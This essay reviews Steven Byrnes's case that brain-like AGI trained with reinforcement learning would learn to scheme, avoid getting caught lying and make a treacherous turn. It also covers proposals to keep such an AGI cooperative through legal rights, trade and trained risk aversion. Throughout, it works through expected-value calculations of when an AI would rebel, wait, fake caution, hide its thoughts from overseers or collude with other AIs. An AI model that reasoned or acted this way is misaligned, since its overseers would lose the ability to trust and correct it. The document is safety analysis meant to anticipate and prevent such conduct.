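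Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so the case rests mostly on reasoning about how one would learn.

### A planner that wants what its reward function taught it to want

In a talk to the research group EleutherAI, Byrnes divided the brain into two parts. About 96% of it by volume, including the cortex, starts out producing useless signals and learns over a lifetime. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth and sends out rewards and penalties, such as a penalty for touching a hot stove. Neuroscientists disagree about this division, but engineers already build simpler systems along similar lines using reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and the program increasingly chooses actions that score well. For example, AlphaZero got a reward for winning chess games and became extremely good at chess.

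Byrnes's argument about a brain-like AGI goes roughly like this:

1. An AGI that can found companies or make discoveries without human help can't be choosing its actions at random. Something must explain how it finds the few actions that work.
2. In a brain-like AGI, the explanation is that it wants certain things to happen, predicts where each plan would lead, and picks the plan most likely to bring them about.
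3. Its wants grow out of its reward function, which programmers write. They can reward anything they can express in code, such as a better solar cell or a rising share price.
4. Neither planning nor learning requires any concern for people. The AGI will lack that concern unless the programmers include a reward that produces it, and nobody yet knows how to write one.
5. The AGI will therefore help people when that is useful to it, and deceive or harm them when that is more useful.

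Byrnes supports this with engineers' experience that reinforcement learning programs often exploit loopholes in their objectives. A harmless-sounding goal doesn't solve the problem. An AGI whose only goal is to make a person happy might drug them by force, because that is more certain to work than asking what they would like.

### From "it is bad to lie" to "it is bad to get caught lying"

Suppose programmers try to make an AGI honest by punishing it for lying. It lies 100 times during training, and they notice and penalise 90 of the lies. If the AGI expected a penalty for every lie, it would be wrong ten times, whereas if it expected one only when it was caught, it would be right every time. According to *Social drives 1*, another of Byrnes's essays, a learned desire lasts only if it keeps predicting reward. The AGI should therefore gradually lose any desire to be honest and keep the desire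 not to get caught. It would also learn from the ten undetected lies which lies are safe.

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes applies this argument to any reward function that depends only on what an outside observer could see. He thinks nearly all reward functions in use are of this kind. If he is right, punishing an AGI for the lies people notice can give it something like the bookkeeper's fear of a fine, but can't give it guilt, which doesn't depend on being caught.

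Byrnes argues that the AGI could learn "don't lie unless it's safe", even though "don't lie" is simpler, because game-playing programs already learn exceptions like this. In Pac-Man, for example, they learn to avoid the ghosts except when the ghosts turn blue.

Programmers could also set traps, giving the AGI opportunities to break a rule that only look safe and punishing it for taking them. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for several failed escapes. If a riot later leaves the guards dead and the front door open, the prisoner will still walk out. He has learned that those earlier attempts would fail, but he wants freedom as much as ever. Traps might make an AGI cautious, since it couldn't be sure which opportunities were real, but Byrnes doubts that they would change what it wants. He would call it a schemer even if it never found a safe opportunity and always behaved perfectly.

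The comparison has a weakness: the prisoner wanted to be free before anyone punished him, while early training might have more influence on an AGI whose wants are still forming. Byrnes calls the basic argument "not airtight" because reinforcement learning often fails to find the strategy that would earn the most reward.

### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

People also learn from rewards and penalties, and most of them don't turn out ruthless. Byrnes thinks this is because the human reward function includes social drives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he concentrates on two:

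- **Sympathy Reward** makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering.
- **Approval Reward** works in the same way when the friend's feelings are about oneself. It is pleasant to think that a friend admires what one is doing, and unpleasant to think that the friend despises it.

Approval Reward can operate when nobody else is there. A man who finds a wallet on an empty street may imagine what his best friend would think if he kept it. According to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), also by Byrnes, that thought is enough to trigger a penalty in the brain. His friend can't read his mind, but his own reward system responds to his thoughts, so it can penalise a plan he hasn't carried out. With enough repetition, this leads people to take pride in keeping rules even when they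 are alone.

An ordinary reward function has no access to an AI's thoughts. Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to learn a "desire to be noticed following the rules", which isn't the same as pride in following them.

Sympathy Reward would not be enough by itself. An AGI that only wanted people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Approval Reward should discourage this, because people would hate the plan, and an AGI that cared what they thought of it would find their hatred unpleasant.

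Byrnes estimates that about 99% of people are motivated to follow norms for their own sake, and expects that none of these AGIs would be unless programmers build in something like Approval Reward. The experiments on rule-following and cheating support the first claim only loosely. More than half of the participants in the traffic-light experiment waited when the rule was their only reason to wait. But roughly half of people cheat at least a little in the usual cheating tasks when nobody can catch them, so the motive may be widespread but fairly weak. The brain circuits behind the two rewards are also hypothetical.

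### What high-functioning sociopaths can prove

Byrnes told EleutherAI that high-functioning sociopaths show that a mind can work like a human brain without any built-in motive for compassion or friendship. One example is enough to show that this is possible, but he isn't estimating how often an AGI would turn out this way. He also thinks an AGI without compassion would be easier to build, because compassion has to be added to the code.

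Sociopaths are an imperfect example of a mind without social drives, because Byrnes accepts that they have some, though very different ones from other people's. In the comments on the 2025 essay, he suggests that their Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward are weak, while some have a strong drive for dominance. The game experiments also found traces of ordinary social feeling, such as guilt, in some high scorers. So sociopaths show that someone can be intelligent with unusually little compassion, but not that a mind with no social drives could become intelligent.

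Psychopathic traits also tend to include impulsiveness, which an AGI need not share. Much of the prison evidence concerns men who broke rules when doing so was plainly against their interests. A patient AGI would be more like the callous but self-controlled Vera. Under close supervision, it should behave much better than most psychopathic prisoners, but its good record would be weaker evidence of how it would behave unsupervised. Byrnes similarly expects an AGI that fears getting caught to wait until it has a very good plan.

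Byrnes's theory may help explain why coldness and impulsiveness often go together. He thinks people carry out long plans largely because each step feels good straight away. Someone saving for a car, for example, is already proud of saving. A person with weak Approval Reward would feel less of this pride, and so have less reason to be patient. Byrnes expects an AGI to care about future results directly and not to need pride, but nobody has shown that a brain-like system could plan years ahead this way.

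### When rebellion pays

Suppose that an AGI values continued cooperation with its overseers at 10, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If it is risk-neutral, it cares only about the average outcome. With a chance p of success, rebelling is worth

100 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 100p

This is more than 10 once p is above 10%.

| Chance of success | Cooperating is worth | Rebelling is worth | The AGI's choice |
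|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 2 | Cooperate |
| 9% | 10 | 9 | Cooperate |
| 11% | 10 | 11 | Rebel |
| 60% | 10 | 60 | Rebel |

The figures are invented, and the threshold depends heavily on them. If a takeover were worth 1,000, the AGI would rebel at any chance above 1%. In the table, the AGI's motives are the same in every row, so its overseers could watch it become more capable, with its chance of success rising from 2% to 9%, without seeing any change in its conduct.

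Now suppose that the AGI would feel guilty about betraying people, and that this guilt would lower the value of rebelling by 50 whether or not the rebellion succeeded. Rebelling would then be worth 100p − 50, and the threshold would rise to 60%. If guilt lowered the value by more than 90, the AGI would cooperate even if it were certain to win. Trade, law or an aversion to risk might also raise the threshold, but without guilt, the AGI would still rebel at a high enough chance of success, as long as it valued a takeover more than cooperation.

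An AGI might also wait long after its chance of success had passed 10%. If its chance were 15% now and it expected 60% next year, rebelling today would be worth 15 and waiting about 60, plus whatever it gained from cooperating in the meantime. It could instead rebel with a chance below 10% if it learned that its overseers were about to replace it, as in the last-round problem from repeated games. Further cooperation might then be worth only 3, and a 4% chance of success would be enough.

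In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this general pattern the "treacherous turn". An AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough to win, so good behaviour during testing is poor evidence of good motives. Byrnes uses Bostrom's term and explains, in his account of reward functions, how ordinary training could give an AI a reason to behave this way.

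An AGI could also overestimate its chances and rebel too early, like an overconfident robber. The failed attempt would warn people if it did limited damage and they recognised it as a rebellion.

### Does human honesty need some chance of getting caught?

If Approval Reward makes people decent, programmers could try to build it into an AGI. But Approval Reward might work in people only because they can rarely be sure of getting away with bad behavior. Byrnes was undecided about this for a long time, and his 2026 notes present the question as an argument between an imaginary pessimist and optimist.

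When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist argues that he imagines this only because getting caught seems possible. A superintelligent AGI could think of lies that nobody would ever detect, and then nothing would stop it from telling them. On this view, Approval Reward produces cooperation among people of similar power, who can catch and shame one another. An AGI that wanted admiration and had enough power could even brainwash people into adoring it.

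The optimist replies that people also want to live up to the standards of someone who could never catch them misbehaving, such as a cartoon character. Nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character into liking them. The pessimist answers that people tend to start thinking or behaving badly when isolated or given unchecked power over others. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who in Byrnes's view stayed sane and humble through 30 years of power in Singapore. This is a single, debatable case, and the optimist admits that Lee's power was never absolute.

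The optimist then points out that Byrnes fears getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind it. Yet he readily contradicts people in public when he is confident that he is right, knowing that they will think less of him. So disapproval can't be his main fear. He takes pride in being honest and correct, and he fears falling short of that, even in private.

Byrnes concludes that pride in one's virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in certain set-ups. Much depends on where the pride comes from. Suppose Bob becomes a proud wine expert because the friends he admires love wine. His pride then depends on their approval. If he loved wine first, he might come to admire other people who love it, and then take pride in being like them.

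Byrnes thinks the first route, learning from people's approval, is dangerous for an AGI. People approve of an AGI when it seems honest, whether or not it is, so an AGI that learned from their approval would probably learn to seem honest. He would rather start with an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding, which he hopes would grow into pride in finding and sharing the truth. This is his favourite plan, but he expects it to fail. He admits that it looks convoluted and that he hasn't fully worked out the mechanism.

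His evidence for lasting pride is mostly introspection. Heck and colleagues provide some support, having found that fearful people were no more honest than others when nobody could catch them. But the prizes were small, and the participants went back to ordinary lives where others could still catch them. No experiment has tested people who knew that nobody could ever hold them accountable for anything.

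### Could real honesty be the better strategy?

A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 essay suggests that training might favour sincere honesty after all. Someone who only pretended to care about their friends, and exploited them whenever it was safe, would probably be found out and end up with fewer close friends, because pretending takes effort and other people are good at detecting it. An AGI's overseers would have further advantages, because they could record everything it did, repeat a situation with small changes and examine its internal workings.

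Byrnes replies that a calculating agent can copy whatever a sincere one does for as long as this benefits it. He doesn't think keeping track of two stories is difficult, since people easily switch between discussing a television character and discussing the actor. In his view, lying tires most people emotionally because they aren't sociopaths. He also expects a capable AGI to recognise many artificial tests. If overseers looked inside an AGI and found it scheming, training a new one the same way would give the same result, and punishing the thoughts they detected would teach the AGI to hide them.

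His reply is strongest for an AGI that can reliably tell when it is safe to cheat. If safe opportunities were rare and mistakes had severe consequences for the AGI, never cheating might serve its goals almost as well as cheating selectively. But the AGI would then be like the bookkeeper who never steals because judging each case is tiresome, and it would have less reason to keep to this policy as its judgement improved.

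### Language models that learn from people

The most obvious objection is that today's AI systems mostly don't behave like sociopaths. Byrnes agrees that large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT, are mostly not ruthless. These models first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing. He attributes their behavior to the fact that they get most of their abilities by imitating people, most of whom aren't ruthless.

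He doesn't find this reassuring about superintelligence, because he thinks imitation can't go far beyond what people already know. Developers will either replace language models with something more like a brain or extend them with so much reinforcement learning that the early imitation hardly matters. He expects the resulting AI to be ruthless in both cases.

To explain the limit, Byrnes imagines millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans invented writing, science and industry without outside help, and he doubts that the models could do anything similar. They would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he argues that the choice would have to depend on whether the ideas achieved some goal. Over the centuries, pursuit of that goal would replace what the models had learned from people.

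Byrnes wrote this in February 2026. Language models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so it is now harder to argue that what they can discover is tightly limited. But his sealed world is a much harder test, because they would have to keep building new fields on top of one another without human input.

Another commenter thinks it more likely than not that developers could keep a model's good character by continuing to train it as it learns. People interpret new experiences through the values they already have, and a model might do the same. Byrnes asks where the training material would come from once the model had moved far beyond human knowledge, and the two didn't settle the question.

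He says it would count against his view if a company trained a model with reinforcement learning alone, starting from random settings, and the model turned out not to be psychopathic. He would "definitely feel confused" by that result, but he adds that this is weaker than changing his mind.

### Evidence from present systems

Evidence from language models can't confirm a prediction about brain-like AGI, but it shows that judging a model's motives from its conduct is already hard. Byrnes points out in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers have often lied and cheated. OpenAI's o3, for example, told many obvious lies. Developers know how to train obvious misconduct away, but afterwards they can't tell whether the model has learned to be honest or only to avoid the lies that people notice.

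Byrnes thinks such training probably hasn't produced serious scheming yet, partly because it gives models little reason to plan beyond the task at hand. That could change if developers remove this limit to make their models more capable.

In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he also mentions hearing that today's language models already adjust their behaviour to what people seem to be looking for, which is called "eval awareness". A cashier who thinks the camera may be working has a reason to be honest, whatever his other motives. Likewise, if a model has picked up signs of a test, its good conduct is weak evidence of how it would behave given clear signs that nobody was watching.

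## Judging whether trade, law or risk aversion could keep such an AGI cooperative

People could live safely alongside an AGI that cared nothing for them if cooperating always served its goals better than rebelling. In the earlier example, where it valued cooperation at 10, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0, it would rebel once its chance of success passed 10%. Trade, law and a reputation the AGI wanted to keep might raise that threshold by making cooperation worth more. Risk aversion would make an uncertain takeover less attractive. None of these proposals requires knowing how to give an AGI sympathy or guilt.

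### Giving an AGI something to lose

An AI that its owners can alter or shut down at any moment has good reason to hide any goal they would dislike, and little to lose by trying to escape. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, proposes letting such AIs own property, make contracts and sue. They could then pursue their goals openly, and would risk losing that freedom if they broke the law.

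Barnett's example is an AI of roughly human ability that wants only paperclips. If it steals them, people may shut it down, and then it will get no more. If it can earn money, it can buy paperclips year after year without hiding anything. Barnett thinks the same reasoning applies to the vast majority of possible goals, though not to an AI whose goal was to steal. He would let AIs earn money but keep some controls on them. Letting them earn it would cost little if they turned out to care about people, since they could give their earnings back.

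In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) also expect AGIs to have goals that conflict with human ones by default. They model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's best choice is to permanently disempower or destroy the other, even though fighting would harm both. A right not to suffer needless harm, like the one that protects some animals, would change little. The rights that corporations already have, to hold property, make contracts and sue for damages, would help more. These would allow many small trades over a long period, and they argue that the gains from trade would far exceed the gains from war, much as economic ties tend to promote peace between countries.

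In the running example, rights that raised the value of cooperating from 10 to 40 would raise the threshold for rebellion from 10% to 40% by giving the AGI more to lose, without making it any kinder.

### Breaking the law could still pay

In the comments on Barnett's essay, Byrnes compares the proposal to handing burglars our money so that they needn't pick our locks. Wherever the law sets its limits, an AI that wants something beyond them will look for ways to get it without being caught. An AI that wants paperclips can make more of them if it can own property, but it may make still more if it also secretly releases a virus, since AIs don't get sick.

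Suppose that an AI is in business with people who manage their side of the contract badly, and that its wealth would double if it released a virus that killed them. It would have a 40% chance of getting caught and losing everything. If it starts with 100, releasing the virus would leave it with 0.6 × 200 = 120 on average. That is more than 100, so a risk-neutral AI would release it.

Barnett cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that war between rational opponents results from failed bargaining, because some peaceful deal would usually leave both sides better off. Byrnes answers that in his example the peaceful deal would be extortion, with the AI demanding money for not releasing the virus. The AI probably couldn't make that threat openly, and if people did pay, the same AI or another could demand more soon afterwards. As AIs grew stronger, people would have less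 to bargain with and would get worse terms.

Barnett thinks people would still be better off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much wealth. He also expects people to become less of an obstacle as they lose influence. Hunter-gatherers, for example, rarely stand in the way of anyone's goals today, so hardly anyone has a reason to fight them. He accepts that humans destroy wild animals' habitats without wishing them harm, but points out that animals can't negotiate or sign contracts. That difference would protect people only if AGIs had a reason to honour the contracts.

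### Laws that depend on people who care about them

Byrnes's broader objection is that law depends on honest enforcers. He thinks societies can keep most of their police, judges, soldiers and tax inspectors honest because about 99% of people care about norms for their own sake, and will shame and punish the other 1% even when doing so is against their own interests. If 99% didn't care, the enforcers would themselves look for profitable ways to break the rules.

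Whether a crime is punished can depend heavily on how likely officials are to refuse bribes. Suppose a fraudster escapes punishment if any one of an inspector, a prosecutor and a judge takes a bribe. All three refuse about 97% of the time if each independently has a 99% chance of refusing, but only one time in a million if each has a 1% chance.

The second figure is too pessimistic, because a selfish official might refuse a bribe if other officials were watching. But somebody would have to watch those officials too. In theory, selfish agents can keep such a system going if each expects punishment for failing to punish others. Mutual defection is also stable, though, and Byrnes thinks a large coalition of AGIs could agree to abandon the old rules together if they all gained by it. He is open to designs that treat every participant as a potential thief, as the designers of cryptocurrencies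 do. He expects this to be harder in the physical world, where people have vulnerable bodies and can't see everything that goes on.

Byrnes's argument requires only a large majority who care enough about the rules to enforce them, not exactly 99%. The ring experiment supports this a little, since cooperation was clearly lower only in the groups where half the students had high psychopathy scores, though the game had no police or courts.

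The argument also depends on who holds power. While people still run the courts and armies, a few uncaring AGIs would be in much the same position as callous people today, facing enforcers who mostly care about others, although the AGIs might be far better at avoiding detection. The situation Byrnes fears would come later, once AGIs did most of the enforcing.

Barnett doubts that respect for the law is built into human nature. He thinks people invented property rights and contracts because these helped them cooperate, and only later came to care about them. He expects rational AIs facing similar problems to adopt similar motives. Byrnes agrees that culture supplies many of the rules, but thinks people have an innate drive to do what would look good to those they respect. If Byrnes is right, an AGI without that drive could learn every rule of a culture and treat them all as facts about what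 other agents punish.

### Whether antisocial acts seldom pay

The two also disagree about why most people don't rob or defraud one another. Barnett thinks the main reason is that such acts usually fail. If fraud reliably made people rich, others would copy the fraudsters until dishonesty became normal. His example is students cheating with ChatGPT, which became common because it works. He expects schools to change their rules, perhaps by requiring supervised work, until cheating no longer works.

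Byrnes replies that most people have never looked for profitable crimes. Theft doesn't occur to him, so he never gets as far as rejecting it as too risky. He suspects that anyone who studied crime for months, as seriously as people study economics, would find crimes with a negligible chance of detection. He has known two high-functioning sociopaths, one of whom lied habitually and became head of research at a major university. Many other sociopaths are in prison, but Byrnes attributes this to handicaps such as impulsiveness.

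Two acquaintances are too small a sample to prove much. The traffic-light experiment supports Byrnes on motive, since more than half of the participants waited even though they had no penalty to fear. Nero and colleagues' survey also suggests that many crimes go unpunished, but it can't show that crime is profitable, because many of the offences in it made no money.

Barnett could be right about people but wrong about AGIs. If 99 out of 100 frauds would fail, a person who picked one at random would be foolish to try it. An AGI that could identify the one that would succeed would not have that reason to hold back. The law would therefore have to withstand the best plan the AGI could find, and the AGI would presumably find better plans as it became more capable.

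### Promises to a partner who can't retaliate

Instead of courts, people might rely on an AGI's wish to be known for keeping its word. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a young AI that offers people a wonderful future if they let it grow into a superintelligence. They can still shut it down when it makes the promise, but by the time it has to keep the promise, they won't be able to, and it would gain nothing from their trust.

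The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how this restraint could fade. With the earlier payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth 2.5 a round and a betrayal brings 5 once. Let d be what the AGI gets in each later round, after people have stopped cooperating with it. A selfish AGI keeps cooperating only if the weight w that it puts on the next round satisfies

w ≥ 2.5/(5 − d)

With d at 1, the threshold is 0.625, as before. If the AGI learns to manage better without human help and d rises to 2, the threshold becomes 0.83. At 2.5, the AGI does as well alone as with people, and the threshold reaches 1, so no amount of patience is enough, even if no one has announced a last round.

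The supplement gives the historical parallel of European colonists, who made treaties with Native American nations and broke some of them once those nations could no longer resist. The colonists had no spotless reputation to protect, and other powers' opinion of them didn't stop them. Some rulers, however, generously rewarded foreign supporters they no longer needed. The supplement attributes this generosity to a sense of honour, which evolved because natural selection could produce a simple distaste for cheating more easily than a talent for working out when a reputation is at stake. An AGI's training might not take the same shortcut.

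Even a sincere promise from a young AI may not keep it cooperative. The superintelligence it becomes might feel no more bound by that promise than most adults feel by what they said at age four.

People also can't tell which promises would last. The supplement compares their position to that of someone deciding whether to buy a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one nothing, so the purchase makes sense only if the car is more than 80% likely to work. A dishonest salesman who sees that the buyer can't tell the difference will bring out a broken one. An AGI could offer people tools for checking its honesty, but they would then have to judge whether the tools were reliable.

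### When several AGIs need one another

All of this assumes a single AGI that no longer needs anyone. If several AGIs had similar power, each would still need the others' cooperation, and a reputation for breaking promises would make that cooperation harder to get. Barnett adds that a strong AI may later be weaker than its successors. AIs might therefore uphold a rule against harming weaker agents, partly to protect themselves, as people who expect to grow old have a reason to protect the elderly.

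That would give an AGI a reason to treat people well only if its conduct towards them affected how other AGIs treated it. A later AGI that cared nothing for norms wouldn't spare an earlier one out of gratitude. The AGIs might also keep their promises to each other while breaking their promises to people. Byrnes expects selfish and very competent AGIs to be able to agree to divide up what humans own, since all the AGIs would gain.

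The supplement explains how superintelligences might trust one another. In a test of programs that could read each other's code, one called FairBot cooperated only if it could prove that the other program would too. Any two versions of FairBot cooperate, even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Superintelligences might be able to check each other's minds in a similar way, but people couldn't, so they couldn't join the arrangement.

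A conspiracy of this kind might still fail early on, while people had something to offer. An AGI that expected a small share of the spoils could gain more by reporting the others to people for a reward. The more of the world's wealth and weapons the AGIs controlled, the less that reward would be worth.

### Making an uncertain takeover unattractive

MacAskill and Thornley (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose changing how an AI values resources, whatever it wants them for. Each extra dollar or hour of computing time would matter less to it than the one before. They recommend a utility function of the form

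u(x) = 1 − e^(−αx)

where x is the AI's wealth and α sets how strongly it dislikes risk. Utility rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1, so even the whole universe is worth less than 1.

With α at 0.1, this becomes u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/10), and the payoffs from the running example have these values:

- failed takeover: u(0) = 0
- cooperation: u(10) = 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.632
- successful takeover: u(100) = 1 − e^(−10) ≈ 0.99995

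If rebelling has a probability p of success, its expected value is about p, so the AGI rebels only if p is above roughly 63%. The table shows how this threshold changes with the payoffs.

| Value of cooperating | Value of takeover | Threshold if risk-neutral | Threshold if risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 30 | 100 | 30% | 95% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 3% | 95% |

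Making the prize ten times larger tempts a risk-neutral AGI much more but barely affects the risk-averse one. Risk aversion could also prevent the virus attack, because an AI with α = 0.01 would value its safe 100 at 0.63 and a 60% chance of 200 at only 0.52.

The AGI must also believe that people will pay. If it thinks it has only an 80% chance of receiving the 10, cooperation is worth 0.8 × 0.632, or about 0.51, and the threshold falls to 51%. The threshold can't rise above the AGI's confidence that it will be paid, however large the offer is. So a deal is possible only if the AGI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion.

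When that condition holds, the price can be very low. MacAskill and Thornley take an AI with α at 0.01 per dollar that sees a 50% chance of successful rebellion and a 51% chance of payment. An offer of x dollars is enough if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which works out at about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts the future by 10% a year. A risk-neutral AI would want more than half the universe. If the risk-averse AI were 90% sure of payment, about $81 would do. MacAskill and Thornley recommend paying far more than the minimum, in case people have misjudged the AI's attitude to risk.

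Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. The AI in the example would rather take a 51% chance of $394 than steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. An AI a hundred times as risk-averse would steal the $10, though it would have no interest in taking over the world.

### Training the attitude and keeping it

Developers could train this attitude by offering an AI real gambles, for example $40 for certain or a 50% chance of $100, and rewarding the cautious choice. MacAskill and Thornley think it would be easier to reward the right behaviour accurately here than when training an AI to follow instructions. Anyone who knows the odds of a gamble can calculate the right choice, whereas it can be hard to tell whether an AI that has written millions of lines of code did what it was told. It also wouldn't matter much if the AI ended up with an unintended goal, such as acquiring paperclips, as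 long as it pursued that goal cautiously. In one experiment they cite, 32 training examples were enough to make OpenAI's language model GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles.

An AI that turns down a gamble over $100 might still accept a gamble for control of the world, and developers can't safely test the second case. MacAskill and Thornley suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000. They report that when language models were trained to be cautious at low stakes, the caution carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to questions about astronomically high stakes. An AI that already had ambitious goals might also fake caution during training, so they suggest starting the training before the AI understands its situation well enough to do that.

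A risk-averse AI might also want to take over to prevent disasters. Suppose there is a 20% risk of a catastrophe that a successful takeover would prevent and a payment would only soften. If the AI rebels with a 50% chance of success, it has a 10% chance of suffering the full catastrophe. If it cooperates with a 51% chance of payment, it has a 9.8% chance. MacAskill and Thornley calculate that the AI would still cooperate. But they warn against giving this utility function to an AI whose only goal is human welfare. It might refuse useful work over a tiny risk, or even try to wipe out humanity to rule out a worse future.

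The research organisation Forethought published the report, and a reader of its newsletter objected that cautious AIs would never make the early, failed attempts that could warn people. The reply was that people could pay an AI to reveal its misalignment, which would warn them without the damage. In another discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a defender pointed out that waiting for a failed attempt means accepting a real chance, probably above 1%, that the attempt succeeds.

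### When the AGI can take what it wants

Byrnes mainly objects that the offers work only while people control what the AGI can get. In the comments on his 2026 notes, he imagines an AGI with 100 copies on 100 servers, each with its own income and an untraceable bank account. He doubts that such an AGI would care about an offer of $500.

He also describes a dilemma in asking an AGI how to stop somebody else's dangerous AI. If people check its plan before acting, they may reject a good plan that they don't understand, so the AGI may do better by proposing one that merely sounds good. If they let it act without checking, it can take what it wants at no risk and has no need to rebel.

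MacAskill and Thornley suggest several ways to reward work that is hard to check, including audits, criticism from a rival AI and payment years later. For their example AI, a five-year delay raises the price from $394 to about $633. But if bad advice would become apparent only when it killed everyone, nobody would be left to withhold the payment. Byrnes argues that honest advice would then have to be more likely to prevent disaster than the AGI's rebellion would be, and he is pessimistic about this.

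A commenter who defends the proposal replies that, with this utility function, an AI takes the same gambles whether it has $1 or $1 million, so its other income wouldn't make it take more risks. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because even the risk-averse AGI takes over if it is certain to succeed. A successful takeover has a utility of nearly 1, while the payment in the running example has a utility of only 0.63.

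The same commenter suggests letting a trusted AGI control its own account, so that it could always be sure of payment. Byrnes replies that people would then have released an AGI whose goals they don't share. The commenter concedes that this is a flaw, but remains optimistic that cautious AGIs could protect the world if developers adopted the method widely and early.

MacAskill and Thornley accept that their method won't restrain an AI that is nearly certain of winning. They hope to use it on earlier AIs, which might suspect that any chance to escape was a test. People could pay these AIs to admit to hidden goals and to help work out how to make later ones trustworthy. On this view, risk aversion only has to last until this research succeeds, but that has to happen before an AGI can take over with little risk of failure.

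### What has to stay true as the AGI gets stronger

Each proposal could stop working without any visible change in the AGI's behavior, so overseers would need to look for signs of failure before the AGI could take over.

| Proposal | What has to stay true | What would show that it had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and law | Lawful trade earns the AGI more than the best crime it can find, and the enforcers can't profit by joining in | In staged tests, AIs ignore each other's crimes or take bribes; AIs use their influence to weaken people's property rights |
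| Reputation | The AGI still needs people, or needs other agents who would punish it for betraying people | It keeps promises to strong partners but breaks them to people who can't retaliate, or once it believes their dealings are over |
| Risk aversion | The AGI thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover, and it stays cautious at very high stakes | It turns down a safe payment for a long shot as the prizes grow, or its estimated chance of takeover overtakes its trust in payment |
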